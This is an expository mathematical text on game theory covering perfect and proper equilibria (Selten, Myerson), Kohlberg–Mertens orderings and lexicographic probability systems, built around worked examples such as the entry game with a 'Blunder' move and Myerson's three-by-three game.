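Suppose the entrant in the entry game can also make a purely self-destructive move, Blunder, which Weibull compares to shooting oneself in the foot. The entrant then gets −4 whatever the incumbent does, and the incumbent gets 0 if it planned to yield and 1 if it planned to fight.

| | Yield | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Enter** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Out** | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
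| **Blunder** | −4, 0 | −4, 1 |

Enter and Out both strictly dominate Blunder, so no belief about the incumbent could lead the entrant to choose it, and the Nash equilibria are the same as before. But Yield no longer weakly dominates Fight, because Fight gives the incumbent 1 more against Blunder. If the entrant enters with probability $p_E$ and blunders with probability $p_B$, Yield's lead over Fight is

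$$2p_E-p_B.$$

Fight is therefore a best reply whenever blunders are at least twice as likely as entry. If the entrant means to stay out but enters by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ and blunders with probability $3\varepsilon$, the incumbent gets $\varepsilon$ more from Fight than from Yield. If the incumbent means to fight but yields by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$, the entrant gets 1 from Out and only $2\varepsilon$ from Enter. Out and Fight remain best replies as $\varepsilon$ goes to 0, so (Out, Fight) is now perfect.

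The other equilibria in which the entrant stays out become perfect too. If blunders are exactly twice as likely as entry, the incumbent is indifferent, and any plan that includes fighting with probability one half or more supports such an equilibrium. Yet neither firm has gained an option worth using. The incumbent can justify its threat only by supposing that an entrant who fails to stay out is more likely to have wrecked its own business than to have entered the market.

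### Ranking the mistakes

Myerson's remedy is to require each player's trembles to follow the order of that player's own payoffs. Take a number $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. A fully mixed profile $s$ is *ε-proper* if, for every player $i$ and every two pure strategies $a$ and $b$ of that player,

$$u_i(a,s_{-i})<u_i(b,s_{-i})\quad\text{implies}\quad s_i(a)\le\varepsilon\,s_i(b).$$

In an ε-proper profile, if $a$ is worse than $b$ against the other players' strategies, trembles included, the player uses $a$ at most $\varepsilon$ times as often as $b$. A *proper equilibrium* is a limit of ε-proper profiles as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

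The direction of the second inequality is easy to get wrong. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) states it correctly in the introduction but swaps the two probabilities in the formal definition, which, read literally, would make the better strategy the rare one.

Myerson had already used the term "proper equilibrium" in a 1974 student paper, later published as *An early paper on the refinement of Nash equilibrium*. There it meant something close to Selten's perfect equilibrium, which Myerson had arrived at independently. His 1978 paper gave the term its present meaning.

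Proper equilibrium is based on the idea that players take more care to avoid worse mistakes. Only the ranking of the mistakes matters, though. The definition requires the same factor of $\varepsilon$ between the probabilities of $a$ and $b$ whether $a$ is worse by a millionth of a point or by a million points. It also doesn't compare different players' mistakes. Milgrom and Mollner's *Extended Proper Equilibrium* adds such comparisons, which make a difference only when there are three or more players.

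Every proper equilibrium is perfect. In an ε-proper profile, a pure strategy that is not a best reply has probability at most $\varepsilon$ times that of a best reply, and so at most $\varepsilon$. The profile is therefore ε-perfect, and a limit of ε-perfect profiles as $\varepsilon \to 0$ is a perfect equilibrium.

The converse can fail only if some player has at least three pure strategies. A player with two has only one possible mistake, so there is nothing to rank. In an ε-perfect profile, the worse strategy has probability at most $\varepsilon$ and the better one at least $1-\varepsilon$, so their ratio is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, which goes to zero with $\varepsilon$. Every player in Selten's Horse has two strategies, so every perfect equilibrium of that game is also proper. The two concepts also agree on (Enter, Yield) in the original entry game.

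With Blunder added they disagree. Enter gives the entrant at least 0 and Blunder gives −4, so in every ε-proper profile $p_B\le\varepsilon p_E$. Yield's lead over Fight is then

$$2p_E-p_B\;\ge\;(2-\varepsilon)\,p_E\;>\;0.$$

Fight is always the worse strategy, so its probability is at most $\varepsilon$ times Yield's and goes to zero. Once the incumbent is nearly certain to yield, Enter is the entrant's best strategy, so (Enter, Yield) is the only possible limit. To confirm that it is a limit, let the incumbent choose Yield and Fight in the ratio $1:\varepsilon$, and let the entrant choose Enter, Out and Blunder in the ratio $1:\varepsilon:\varepsilon^2$. The entrant's payoffs are then $2/(1+\varepsilon)$, 1 and −4, which are in the right order for every $\varepsilon$ below 1.

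### Myerson's three-by-three game

The best-known example of a perfect equilibrium that is not proper comes from Myerson's paper. Both players always receive the same payoff, so neither has any reason to threaten or mislead the other, and each cell needs only one number:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| **M** | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| **B** | −9 | −7 | −7 |

The only Nash equilibria are the pure ones (T, L), (M, C) and (B, R). M weakly dominates B, and C weakly dominates R, so (B, R) is not perfect. (T, L) is a strict equilibrium and therefore perfect.

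(M, C) is perfect as well, which is odd. Without B and R, this would be the two-by-two game that Nash used as his example of instability, where T weakly dominates M and L weakly dominates C. With R in the table, M has an advantage over T, since it loses only 7 against R while T loses 9. If player 2 plays L with probability $\ell$ and R with probability $r$, M's lead over T is

$$2r-\ell.$$

So M is at least as good as T if player 2 plays R by mistake at least half as often as L. Similarly, C is at least as good as L for player 2 if player 1 plays B by mistake at least half as often as T. Dán gives each mistake the same probability $\varepsilon$. Player 1 then expects $-8\varepsilon$ from T, $-7\varepsilon$ from M and $-7-2\varepsilon$ from B, so M is the best reply. By symmetry, C is the best reply for player 2, and (M, C) is perfect.

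Equal trembles treat two very different errors alike here. When player 1 is almost certain to play M, a slip from C to L barely lowers player 2's payoff, while a slip from C to R lowers it by about 7. An ε-proper profile close to (M, C) must therefore have $r\le\varepsilon\ell$. Player 1's payoff from T then exceeds the payoff from M by $\ell-2r$, which is at least $(1-2\varepsilon)\ell$ and so positive for small $\varepsilon$. Since M is worse than T, player 1 must play it with at most $\varepsilon$ times the probability of T, so the profile cannot be close to (M, C), and (T, L) is the only proper equilibrium.

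### Why proper equilibria exist

Myerson proved that every finite game has a proper equilibrium. Selten's method does not carry over directly, because he could fix the minimum probabilities before the players chose their strategies. For proper equilibrium, the permitted probability of a mistake depends on how much it lowers the player's payoff, which depends on what the other players do.

The proof first shows that an ε-proper profile exists for each $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. Let $m$ be the largest number of pure strategies that any player has, and let every player give each pure strategy at least the probability

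$$\delta=\frac{\varepsilon^m}{m}.$$

This lower bound keeps every strategy fully mixed and the set of allowed strategies closed and bounded. For any profile $s$ that satisfies the bound, let $F_i(s)$ be the set of player $i$'s strategies $x$ that also satisfy it and have $x(a)\le\varepsilon x(b)$ whenever $a$ does worse than $b$ against $s_{-i}$, so that worse mistakes are less likely. The profile $s$ is ε-proper if each $s_i$ belongs to $F_i(s)$.

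Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees such a profile if these sets meet three conditions.

- They are never empty. Let $r(a)$ be the number of player $i$'s pure strategies that do strictly better than $a$ against $s$, and choose each $a$ with probability proportional to $\varepsilon^{r(a)}$. If $a$ is worse than $b$, then $b$ and everything better than $b$ are better than $a$, so $r(a)\ge r(b)+1$ and the ratio is small enough. Since $r(a)$ is at most $m-1$ and the terms $\varepsilon^{r(a)}$ sum to at most $m$, every resulting probability is at least $\varepsilon^{m-1}/m$, which exceeds $\delta$.
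- They are convex, because the conditions on $x$ are all linear inequalities, which an average of two solutions also satisfies.
- They have a closed graph, meaning that if $s^k$ converges to $s$, $x^k$ converges to $x$ and each $x^k$ is in $F_i(s^k)$, then $x$ is in $F_i(s)$. If $a$ is worse than $b$ against $s$, it is also worse against $s^k$ for large $k$, so $x^k(a)\le\varepsilon x^k(b)$, and the inequality survives in the limit.

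When two pure strategies tie, the definition does not fix their relative probabilities, so $F_i(s)$ can contain many strategies. Brouwer's theorem, which Nash used, would not be enough, because it applies to functions that return a single point.

The last step is the same as Selten's. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, some sequence of ε-proper profiles converges, and its limit is a proper equilibrium.

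The same argument shows that every strict equilibrium is proper. Near a strict equilibrium, each player's equilibrium strategy stays strictly best, so every mixed strategy in $F_i(s)$ gives each other pure strategy at most $\varepsilon$ times the probability of the equilibrium strategy. For small enough $\varepsilon$, the strategies in $F_i(s)$ are then close to the equilibrium. We can therefore apply Kakutani's theorem within a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, and shrinking the neighbourhood gives ε-proper profiles that converge to it.

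### Orderings as strategies

Kohlberg and Mertens found a different route in 1986. Instead of letting the constraints move with the other players' strategies, they built the ranking of mistakes into a fixed set of permitted strategies. A player with $m$ pure strategies chooses an ordering of them, and the game then assigns the probabilities

$$\frac{1}{S},\ \frac{\varepsilon}{S},\ \frac{\varepsilon^2}{S},\ \dots,\ \frac{\varepsilon^{m-1}}{S},\qquad S=1+\varepsilon+\dots+\varepsilon^{m-1},$$

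in that order. The player may also randomise over orderings. Geometrically, the permitted mixed strategies form a *permutahedron*, a solid whose corners are all the rearrangements of one list of numbers. With three pure strategies there are six orderings, and the permutahedron is a hexagon inside the triangle of all mixed strategies. With ten there are 3,628,800.

A player does best by ordering pure strategies from best to worst, since swapping any two that are out of order moves probability to the better one. Suppose $a$ is worse than $b$ in an equilibrium of this perturbed game. Every ordering the player uses puts $a$ after $b$, so each gives $a$ at most $\varepsilon$ times the probability of $b$, and so does any mixture of them. The equilibrium is therefore an ε-proper profile. It exists by Nash's theorem, because the perturbed game is finite, with orderings as its pure strategies.

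In Myerson's game with $\varepsilon=0.1$, each player's first, second and third choices get probabilities of about 0.901, 0.090 and 0.009. If player 2 ranks the strategies C, L, R, player 1 expects about 0.009 from T, −0.063 from M and −7.18 from B, and so ranks them T, M, B. Player 2's best ordering is then L, C, R. These two orderings are best replies to each other, and the equilibrium they form converges to (T, L) as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to 0.

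Zhang and colleagues note that almost all algorithms for finding proper equilibria use this construction. Sorting a player's strategies by payoff is easy when they are listed in a table, but much harder in a game tree, where the number of strategies can grow exponentially with the size of the tree.

### Do unused strategies still matter?

Properness prevents Blunder from making (Out, Fight) acceptable, because Blunder is the worst thing the entrant can do. It offers no such protection when the strictly dominated strategy is the *cheaper* mistake. Hillas and Kohlberg discuss a game in which player 1 can take a safe payoff of 2 or enter a game with player 2:

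| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |
| **Enter, then U** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Enter, then D** | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

Entering and choosing D gives player 1 at most 1, so staying out strictly dominates it, but D still affects which equilibria are proper. If player 2 plans R, entering with D gives player 1 one point less than staying out, and entering with U gives two points less. Properness therefore makes U the less likely mistake, so player 2 is right to plan R, and (Stay out, R) is a proper equilibrium. If we delete the D row, L weakly dominates R, and player 2 must choose L. Player 1 then enters and gets 4. So whether an equilibrium is proper can depend on an option that player 1 would never use, just as perfection depended on Blunder.

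Adding a redundant strategy can change the answer too. Suppose we give player 1 a fourth row that stands for staying out with probability 3/4 and entering with U otherwise. Its payoffs are (2.5, 4) against L and (1.5, 3.75) against R. Player 1 could always have randomised in this way, so the new row offers nothing new. If player 2 chooses L with probability $q$, the new row gives player 1 $1.5+q$ and the D row only $1-q$. In an ε-proper profile D therefore has at most $\varepsilon$ times the new row's probability. Writing $u$, $d$ and $n$ for the probabilities of U, D and the new row, L's lead over R for player 2 is

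$$u+\tfrac14 n-4d,$$

which is positive once $\varepsilon$ is below 1/16. Player 2 must therefore play L in the limit, and every proper equilibrium in which player 1 stays out has disappeared. (An exact copy of an existing pure strategy is harmless, because the player can split the old probability between the copies.)

Someone might suspect that games with an outside option are a special case. Koriyama and Núñez (2013), in *Hybrid Procedures*, have an example of another kind, and dropping one of its rows leaves this game:

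| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **M** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| **T** | 2, 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 4 |

L strictly dominates C. Without the C column, M weakly dominates T, and (M, L) is the only perfect equilibrium and so the only proper one. With C present, player 1 prefers T when C is a likelier mistake than R, and M when R is likelier. Suppose player 1 plays M. Player 2 then gets about 0 from C and −1 from R, so R is the worse and therefore rarer mistake, and player 1 should switch to T. If player 1 plays T, player 2's best reply is R, and player 1 should switch back to M.

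The only remaining possibility is that C and R are equally likely, which for small $\varepsilon$ requires that they give player 2 the same payoff. They do when player 1 plays M with probability 4/5. In the only proper equilibrium, player 1 therefore mixes T and M in the ratio 1 to 4 and player 2 plays L. This gives player 2 a payoff of 2.2, compared with 2 from (M, L). Adding C, which player 2 never plays, replaces the old solution with one that has a different payoff.

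A natural response is to remove the problematic strategies before looking for proper equilibria, but this can select outcomes that no proper equilibrium of the full game produces, as deleting C does here. Koriyama and Núñez found this problem in two-stage procedures like the one Larry Samuelson suggested in 1992, which first eliminates strategies using common knowledge that players avoid weakly dominated ones, then uses properness to select among what remains.

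They also found a condition under which this cannot happen. Some order of deleting weakly dominated strategies must reduce the game to a single profile, and whenever a player is indifferent between two of their strategies, given what the others do, the others must also be indifferent between those two strategies. (The exact condition extends this to mixed strategies.) Many models of voting satisfy the indifference requirement, since the voters' payoffs depend only on who wins. The game with columns L, C and R violates it, because against L player 1 gets 2 from either row, while player 2 gets 3 if player 1 chooses T and 2 if player 1 chooses M. Under the condition, deletion leads to the outcome of some proper equilibrium of the full game, but it may still discard other proper equilibria, as it does in the game with the outside option.

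Hillas and Kohlberg reject (Stay out, R) even when D is in the table. They argue that player 2 should not treat entry as a mistake, because a rational player 1 would give up a certain payoff of 2 only in the hope of getting 4, and so would go on to choose U. More generally, they hold that a solution should not depend on dominated strategies. In their theory of strategic stability, Kohlberg and Mertens try to meet that standard by taking sets of equilibria, rather than single equilibria, as solutions.

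On the other side, van Damme argues that full independence from dominated strategies is too strong a requirement. He has given examples in which requiring a solution to survive repeated deletion leads to highly counterintuitive results, and he cites laboratory experiments by Cooper and colleagues (1990) in which strictly dominated strategies seem to have influenced how people played. The experiments are evidence about behaviour and do not settle what a perfectly rational player ought to regard as relevant. Accepting his defence also changes the case against perfection, because if dominated strategies may legitimately affect a solution, Blunder's effect is not in itself a fault. The objection to (Out, Fight) must then be that the incumbent is wrong about which mistakes are likely, and that depends on whether mistakes that lose more payoff really are rarer.

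## What is a lexicographic belief?

The incumbent's choice between Yield and Fight depended on whether Enter or Blunder is the more likely mistake. But an incumbent that is certain of Out gives both moves probability zero, so ordinary probabilities cannot rank one as more likely than the other. *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) modifies the standard theory of choice to allow such a ranking.

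### What expected utility leaves out

The theory concerns one person who chooses among *acts* without knowing the true *state* of the world. For a player in a game, the acts are the player's own strategies and the states are the combinations of strategies the opponents might use. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser has a single probability distribution over the states. As in the entry game, a state with probability zero adds nothing to any expected payoff, so the person may choose a weakly dominated act.

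The person also cannot work out what to believe after an event to which they gave probability zero. The probability of an event $T$ given an event $S$ is $p(S\cap T)/p(S)$, which is 0/0 if $S$ had probability zero. For example, an incumbent that was certain the entrant would choose Out, and then learns that it did not, cannot calculate how likely a blunder is.

Requiring every state to have positive probability would solve both problems, but Blume and colleagues reject this requirement as too restrictive. In the equilibrium (Enter, Yield), each firm is certain of what the other will do, and the requirement would rule out that certainty.

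### Weakening one axiom

In 1963 Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann listed axioms that a person's preferences satisfy exactly when the person maximises expected utility. In their framework an act gives a lottery over prizes in each state, and people can mix two acts by using a random device with known odds. Four of the axioms say that

- the person can rank all acts consistently,
- mixing two acts with the same third act, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged,
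- the person is not indifferent among all acts, and
- the person ranks lotteries in the same way in every state that matters to them at all.

The fifth is the *Archimedean axiom*. If $x$ is better than $y$ and $y$ is better than $z$, then some mixture that gives both $x$ and $z$ positive probability is better than $y$, and another such mixture is worse than $y$. So no act can be so much better than another that even the smallest chance of it decides the choice.

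Blume and colleagues keep the first four axioms and impose the Archimedean axiom only on acts that differ in a single state. The person still makes ordinary trade-offs between prizes within any one state, so a single real-valued utility function $u$ is enough. But a gain in one state, however large, may no longer make up for a loss in another.

Preferences satisfy the weaker axioms exactly when some *lexicographic probability system* (LPS) represents them. An LPS is a list $p=(p_1,\dots,p_K)$ of probability distributions over the states. Each act $x$ has one expected payoff for every level of the list,

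$$E_k(x)=\sum_{\omega}p_k(\omega)\,u(x_\omega),\qquad k=1,\dots,K,$$

where $x_\omega$ is what the act gives in state $\omega$. The person prefers $x$ to $y$ if $E_k(x)>E_k(y)$ at the first level where the two differ. Dictionaries order words in the same way, by the first letter that differs. We can think of $p_1$ as the person's main theory of what will happen and $p_2$ as the theory they consult if the main one leaves a tie. With $K=1$ this is ordinary expected utility.

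The proof uses a theorem that Melvin Hausner published in 1954. As *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) explains, people who satisfy every axiom of expected utility except continuity (the Archimedean requirement) still act as if they maximised expected utility, but their utilities are vectors that they compare lexicographically. Blume and colleagues describe each act by its list of utilities, one per state, so each entry of Hausner's vector is a weighted sum of those utilities. No weight in the first entry can be negative, because improving an act in that state would then make the act worse overall. Dividing the weights by their sum turns them into probabilities. A later entry can give a state a negative weight, but only if an earlier entry gives it a positive one. Adding a large enough multiple of the earlier entries removes the negative weights without changing any choice, because a later entry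 matters only when the earlier ones are tied.

The first level of an LPS is unique, but the later ones are not. *Lexicographic Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* (Blume, 1986) gives an example with two states. A person with the levels (1/2, 1/2) and (1, 0) makes the same choices as one with the levels (1/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 1/4), because (3/4, 1/4) is the average of (1/2, 1/2) and (1, 0). An LPS never needs more levels than there are states.

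An LPS has *full support* if every state has positive probability at some level. Full support corresponds to a stronger version of the fourth axiom, in which the person ranks lotteries the same way in every state, so every state matters.

### How the levels work

Suppose that in the original entry game, without Blunder, the incumbent's first level is certainty that the entrant stays out and its second is certainty that the entrant enters. Its expected payoffs are

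| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 3 | 2 |
| **Fight** | 3 | 0 |

The incumbent's options tie at the first level and Yield does better at the second, so the incumbent plans to yield, even though its main theory is that the entrant will stay out.

Blume and colleagues illustrate the strict priority of the first level with a die that could conceivably land on an edge. At level 1, each of the six faces has probability 1/6. At level 2, each of the twelve edges has probability 1/12. Bet X pays $v$ dollars if the die shows a 1. Bet Y pays one dollar if it shows a 2 or lands on an edge. With utility equal to money, X is worth $(v/6,\,0)$ and Y is worth $(1/6,\,1)$. No value of $v$ makes the person indifferent between the bets. If $v=1$, the bets tie at the first level and the person chooses Y because it is worth more at the second. If $v=1.01$, X is worth more at the first level,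 so the person chooses it.

If the prize for landing on an edge rises to a million dollars, Y is worth $(1/6,\ 1{,}000{,}000)$. The person still prefers X at $v=1.01$, giving up an expected million dollars at level 2 to gain an expected sixth of a cent at level 1.

These choices violate the original Archimedean axiom. In the version with the one-dollar prize, X with $v=1.01$ is better than Y, and Y is better than X with $v=1$. The axiom therefore requires that some mixture of the two versions of X that includes the better one be worse than Y. But a mixture that gives the better version probability $\alpha$ has a first-level payoff of $(1+0.01\alpha)/6$, which exceeds Y's $1/6$ for every positive $\alpha$, so no such mixture is worse than Y.

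A second-level belief is therefore different from a small probability, as a game in Blume's 1986 paper shows. Top gives player 1 a payoff of 2 against Left and $1-c$ against Right, while Bottom always gives 1. Player 1 believes Right at the first level and Left at the second. If $c=0$, Top and Bottom tie at the first level, and player 1 chooses Top because it does better at the second. For any positive $c$, player 1 chooses Bottom. An ordinary player who thought Left had a 1% chance would choose Top until $c$ reached about 0.0101. Perfect equilibrium changes at the same point as the lexicographic player's choice, since (Bottom, Right) is not perfect when $c=0$ but is perfect for every positive $c$.

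An LPS with full support solves both of the original problems. If $x$ weakly dominates $y$, then $x$'s expected payoff is at least as high as $y$'s at every level. Full support ensures that some level gives positive probability to a state where $x$ does strictly better, and $x$'s expected payoff is strictly higher at that level. The person therefore prefers $x$ and never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available.

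To find the person's beliefs after learning that an event $S$ has occurred, we discard the levels that give $S$ probability zero and condition each of the others on $S$. Full support guarantees that at least one level remains. Suppose the incumbent's three levels are Out, Enter and Blunder, and it learns that the entrant did not stay out. Its new levels are Enter and Blunder, so it still has definite beliefs after an event to which its first level gave probability zero.

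A person with a lexicographic belief uses the later levels even before any surprise has happened. In sequential equilibrium, a concept for game trees that David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, players also have second theories, but they use them only after play has contradicted the first. The difference matters when both players move at once, because nothing can contradict a player's theory before they choose. In Nash's "example of instability", a player who waits for a contradiction can choose the weakly dominated strategy, but a player with a full-support LPS cannot.

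### Infinitely more likely

Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, call a state $\omega$ *infinitely more likely* than a state $\omega'$ if $\omega$ first gets positive probability at an earlier level:

$$\min\{k:p_k(\omega)>0\}<\min\{k:p_k(\omega')>0\}.$$

In the die example, every face is infinitely more likely than every edge. The corners have probability zero at both levels, so the person ignores them completely and the LPS does not have full support. A third level that assigns each of the eight corners probability 1/8 would give the LPS full support, and every edge would then be infinitely more likely than every corner.

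The order depends only on the level at which each state first appears. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, considers the two-state LPS with levels (1/2, 1/2) and (1, 0). Both states appear in the first level, so neither is infinitely more likely than the other, but the second level makes the first state very slightly more likely. Someone with these beliefs would rather win a dollar in the first state than in the second, but would prefer any larger prize in the second.

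Extending the order from single states to events takes care. Suppose that a coin can land on heads, tails or its edge, and that a person has the levels

$$p_1=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0),\qquad p_2=(\tfrac12,0,\tfrac12).$$

Heads and tails are each infinitely more likely than the edge, but changing what a bet pays on the edge can still reverse a person's preference between two bets on heads and tails. Suppose one bet pays 2 on heads, and another pays 1 on heads and 1 on tails. Their expected payoffs are equal at level 1, and the person prefers the first bet because its expected payoff at level 2 is 1, compared with 1/2 for the second. If the second bet also pays 2 on the edge, its expected payoff at level 2 rises to 3/2 and the person switches to it. The edge can decide the choice here because heads has positive probability at both levels.

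### From ranked beliefs to trembles and back

Selten and Myerson described unlikely moves with sequences of ordinary probabilities that go to zero. To get such a sequence from an LPS, we choose numbers $r_1,\dots,r_{K-1}$ between 0 and 1 and form the *nested mixture*

$$r\,\square\,p=(1-r_1)p_1+r_1\Big[(1-r_2)p_2+r_2\big[(1-r_3)p_3+\cdots\big]\Big].$$

The first distribution has weight $1-r_1$, the second $r_1(1-r_2)$, the third $r_1r_2(1-r_3)$, and so on, down to the last, which has weight $r_1r_2\cdots r_{K-1}$. If the incumbent's levels are Out, Enter and Blunder and $r_1=r_2=0.1$, the mixture gives these moves probabilities 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. As every $r_k$ goes to zero, each level's weight becomes negligible compared with that of the level before it.

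Two results in the second 1991 paper convert LPSs into trembles and vice versa. The first is that for any LPS and any finite set of acts, there is a sequence of vectors $r(n)$ converging to zero such that the person prefers $x$ to $y$ exactly when $x$ has the higher expected payoff under every mixture $r(n)\,\square\,p$.

To prove it, suppose that $x$ and $y$ tie at every level before $k$ and that $x$ leads by $B>0$ at level $k$. Let $W$ be the smallest value, over all states, of $x$'s payoff minus $y$'s. The tied levels contribute nothing to the difference in expected payoff, and the levels after $k$ cannot pull it down by more than $W$ allows. If $k<K$, $x$'s lead under the mixture is therefore at least

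$$r_1\cdots r_{k-1}\big[(1-r_k)B+r_kW\big].$$

$W$ may be negative, but the expression is positive once $r_k$ is small enough. (If $k$ is the last level, the lead is $r_1\cdots r_{K-1}B$.) Each pair of acts requires a different bound on $r$, but there are finitely many pairs, so we can satisfy all the bounds at once.

Conversely, suppose that $x$ does better than $y$ under every mixture in the sequence. Letting $r_1$ go to zero shows that $x$ does at least as well as $y$ at level 1. If they tie there, we can remove that level, divide the remaining difference by $r_1$ and repeat the argument at level 2. They cannot tie at every level, since they would then tie under the mixtures too, so $x$ does better at the first level where they differ.

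The die example shows why the set of acts has to be finite. With $r_1=0.001$ and the original one-dollar prize, the mixture ranks X above Y only if $v$ exceeds about 1.006, whereas the LPS does so whenever $v$ exceeds 1. Reducing $r_1$ moves the mixture's threshold closer to 1, but the threshold always stays above 1, so no single mixture ranks Y correctly against all the bets with $v>1$. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (Kambhampati, 2026) states a version that allows infinitely many acts. An act is optimal for the LPS exactly when, along every sequence of mixtures with $r$ going to zero, it eventually beats each act that is not optimal. The point in the sequence at which this happens can depend on the rival act.

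The restriction causes no problem in a finite game. A player has finitely many pure strategies, and their ranking determines which mixed strategies are optimal. For any one payoff table, a player with an LPS therefore ranks the pure strategies exactly as an ordinary player with small enough doubts does. How small the doubts must be depends on the payoffs, as in the example with Top and Bottom.

The second result starts from the trembles. Any sequence of probability distributions $p(n)$ on a finite set of states has a subsequence whose members are all nested mixtures of a single LPS, with $r(n)$ going to zero. The proof constructs the LPS one level at a time:

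1. Choose a subsequence that converges, and call its limit $p_1$. If the distributions equal $p_1$ infinitely often, keep only those and stop.
2. Otherwise, subtract from each $p(n)$ the largest multiple of $p_1$ that leaves no negative probabilities. This multiple tends to 1, because $p(n)$ tends to $p_1$, so the amount left over tends to zero and serves as $r_1(n)$.
3. Rescale what is left so that it sums to 1, and treat these new distributions in the same way to find $p_2$, and so on.

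Each subtraction reduces the probability of at least one more state to zero, so the process stops after at most as many levels as there are states. Having finitely many states also guarantees a convergent subsequence.

We can apply this to the trembles that made (Out, Fight) perfect, in which the entrant entered with probability $\varepsilon$ and blundered with probability $3\varepsilon$. The limit is Out, which forms the first level of the LPS. Removing Out's probability of $1-4\varepsilon$ and rescaling leaves Enter with probability 1/4 and Blunder with probability 3/4, for every $\varepsilon$. These form the second and last level, where the incumbent gets 0.5 from Yield and 0.75 from Fight. If instead the entrant blunders with probability $\varepsilon^2$, the rescaled remainder gives Enter probability $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, which tends to 1, so Enter alone forms the second level and Blunder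 forms a third. The incumbent then gets 2 from Yield at the second level and 0 from Fight. The incumbent prefers Fight under the first belief and Yield under the second because only the second makes Enter infinitely more likely than Blunder.

The result guarantees an LPS only for a subsequence because the ranking of mistakes by likelihood may keep changing along the full sequence. If the entrant's most likely mistake is Enter in the odd-numbered terms and Blunder in the even-numbered ones, each set of terms can have its own LPS, but no single LPS fits the whole sequence.

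### Infinitesimal probabilities

One can instead keep a single probability distribution and enlarge the number system. An *infinitesimal* is a positive number smaller than every positive real number. Some number systems contain both the reals and infinitesimals and still obey the usual rules of arithmetic and order. Blume and colleagues prove that a full-support LPS can represent a person's preferences exactly when a single distribution can represent them using probabilities from such a number system, with every state having positive probability.

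Halpern gives the translation. For an infinitesimal $\varepsilon$, the LPS $(p_1,p_2,p_3)$ becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2)\,p_1+\varepsilon\,p_2+\varepsilon^2\,p_3.$$

If two acts first differ at level 2, they differ there by a positive real number times $\varepsilon$. Level 3 can change the total only by a real number times $\varepsilon^2$, which is infinitely smaller, so the ranking agrees with the lexicographic one. Any other infinitesimal would give the same ranking. To recover a lexicographic belief from infinitesimal-valued probabilities, we round each probability to the nearest real number to get the first level, then rescale the remainder and repeat. If a remainder has negative entries, we correct them by adding multiples of the earlier levels, as in the proof from the axioms.

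Infinitesimals make conditional beliefs easy to calculate. If Enter has probability $\varepsilon$ and Blunder $\varepsilon^2$, the probability of Enter given that the entrant did not stay out is $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2)=1/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is infinitely close to 1. Infinitesimals also make it easier to say when beliefs about several opponents are independent. Their disadvantage is that they require an unfamiliar number system, whereas an LPS uses only ordinary probabilities.

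Halpern shows that the two approaches are equivalent when there are finitely many states, but that infinitesimals are more general when there are infinitely many. For example, suppose a natural number is drawn, with every number equally likely, and a person betting on finite sets of numbers always prefers the set with more members. Giving each number the same infinitesimal probability $\varepsilon$ represents these preferences. No LPS does, because the first level to give any number positive probability would have to give every number that same probability, and the total would exceed 1.

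Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, extend the approach to any set of states. They assume that a person can compare all the gambles on offer and satisfies a coherence condition, which rules out accepting exchanges that together guarantee a loss. They do not assume the Archimedean axiom. Such a person ranks gambles by expected values in an extension of the reals made up of power series in an infinitesimal $\varepsilon$. A series is positive when its first nonzero coefficient is positive, so two series are again compared lexicographically.

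### Levels that do not overlap

LPSs are easiest to interpret when no state has positive probability at more than one level. Each later level is then the belief the person would hold after learning that all the earlier ones were wrong. Such an LPS is unique. It also avoids the problem with the coin, because if every state in one event is infinitely more likely than every state in another, then the first event is infinitely more likely than the second.

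For finitely many states, Halpern shows that these LPSs correspond one to one with systems that take conditional probability as basic and define it even for events with probability zero. To recover the LPS from such a system, we take the unconditional probabilities as the first level, then condition on the event that none of the states in that level occurs, and continue until no conditioning event remains. Myerson developed a theory of choice based on such systems in 1986. Blume and colleagues point out that the preferences in his theory need not exclude weakly dominated acts, whereas those in theirs do.

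Adding a hidden state can sometimes remove the overlap from an LPS. In the coin example, suppose that heads can come from an honest toss or a rigged one. The first level can then assign probability to honest heads and tails, and the second to rigged heads and the edge. The levels no longer overlap, and each gives heads, tails and edge the same probabilities as before. But if nobody can tell the two kinds of heads apart, nobody can bet on one against the other, so the person's choices cannot reveal their separate probabilities.

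In some games, the levels must overlap. Blume and colleagues give a game whose only equilibrium has player 1 mixing evenly between T and B, and player 2 mixing evenly between L and C and never playing R. Player 1 must be indifferent between T and B at every level, or one of them would be strictly better. If the levels could not overlap, full support would require player 1's second level to put probability one on R, against which T is better than B. So the second level must also give some probability to C, against which B is better, even though C already has probability one half at the first level.

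## Which lexicographic beliefs support perfect and proper equilibria in two-player games?

A lexicographic belief describes what one player thinks the other will do, so describing an equilibrium requires a belief for each player and conditions that connect the beliefs with the strategies. Blume and colleagues start with conditions that yield exactly the Nash equilibria. Requiring the beliefs to have full support narrows these to the perfect equilibria, and also requiring each belief to respect the other player's preferences narrows them further to the proper equilibria.

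### Lexicographic Nash equilibrium

Let $p^1$ be player 1's LPS over player 2's pure strategies, with levels $p^1_1,\dots,p^1_K$, and let $p^2$ be player 2's LPS over player 1's. The two lists can have different lengths. A pure strategy $a$ of player 1 has one expected payoff for each level of $p^1$:

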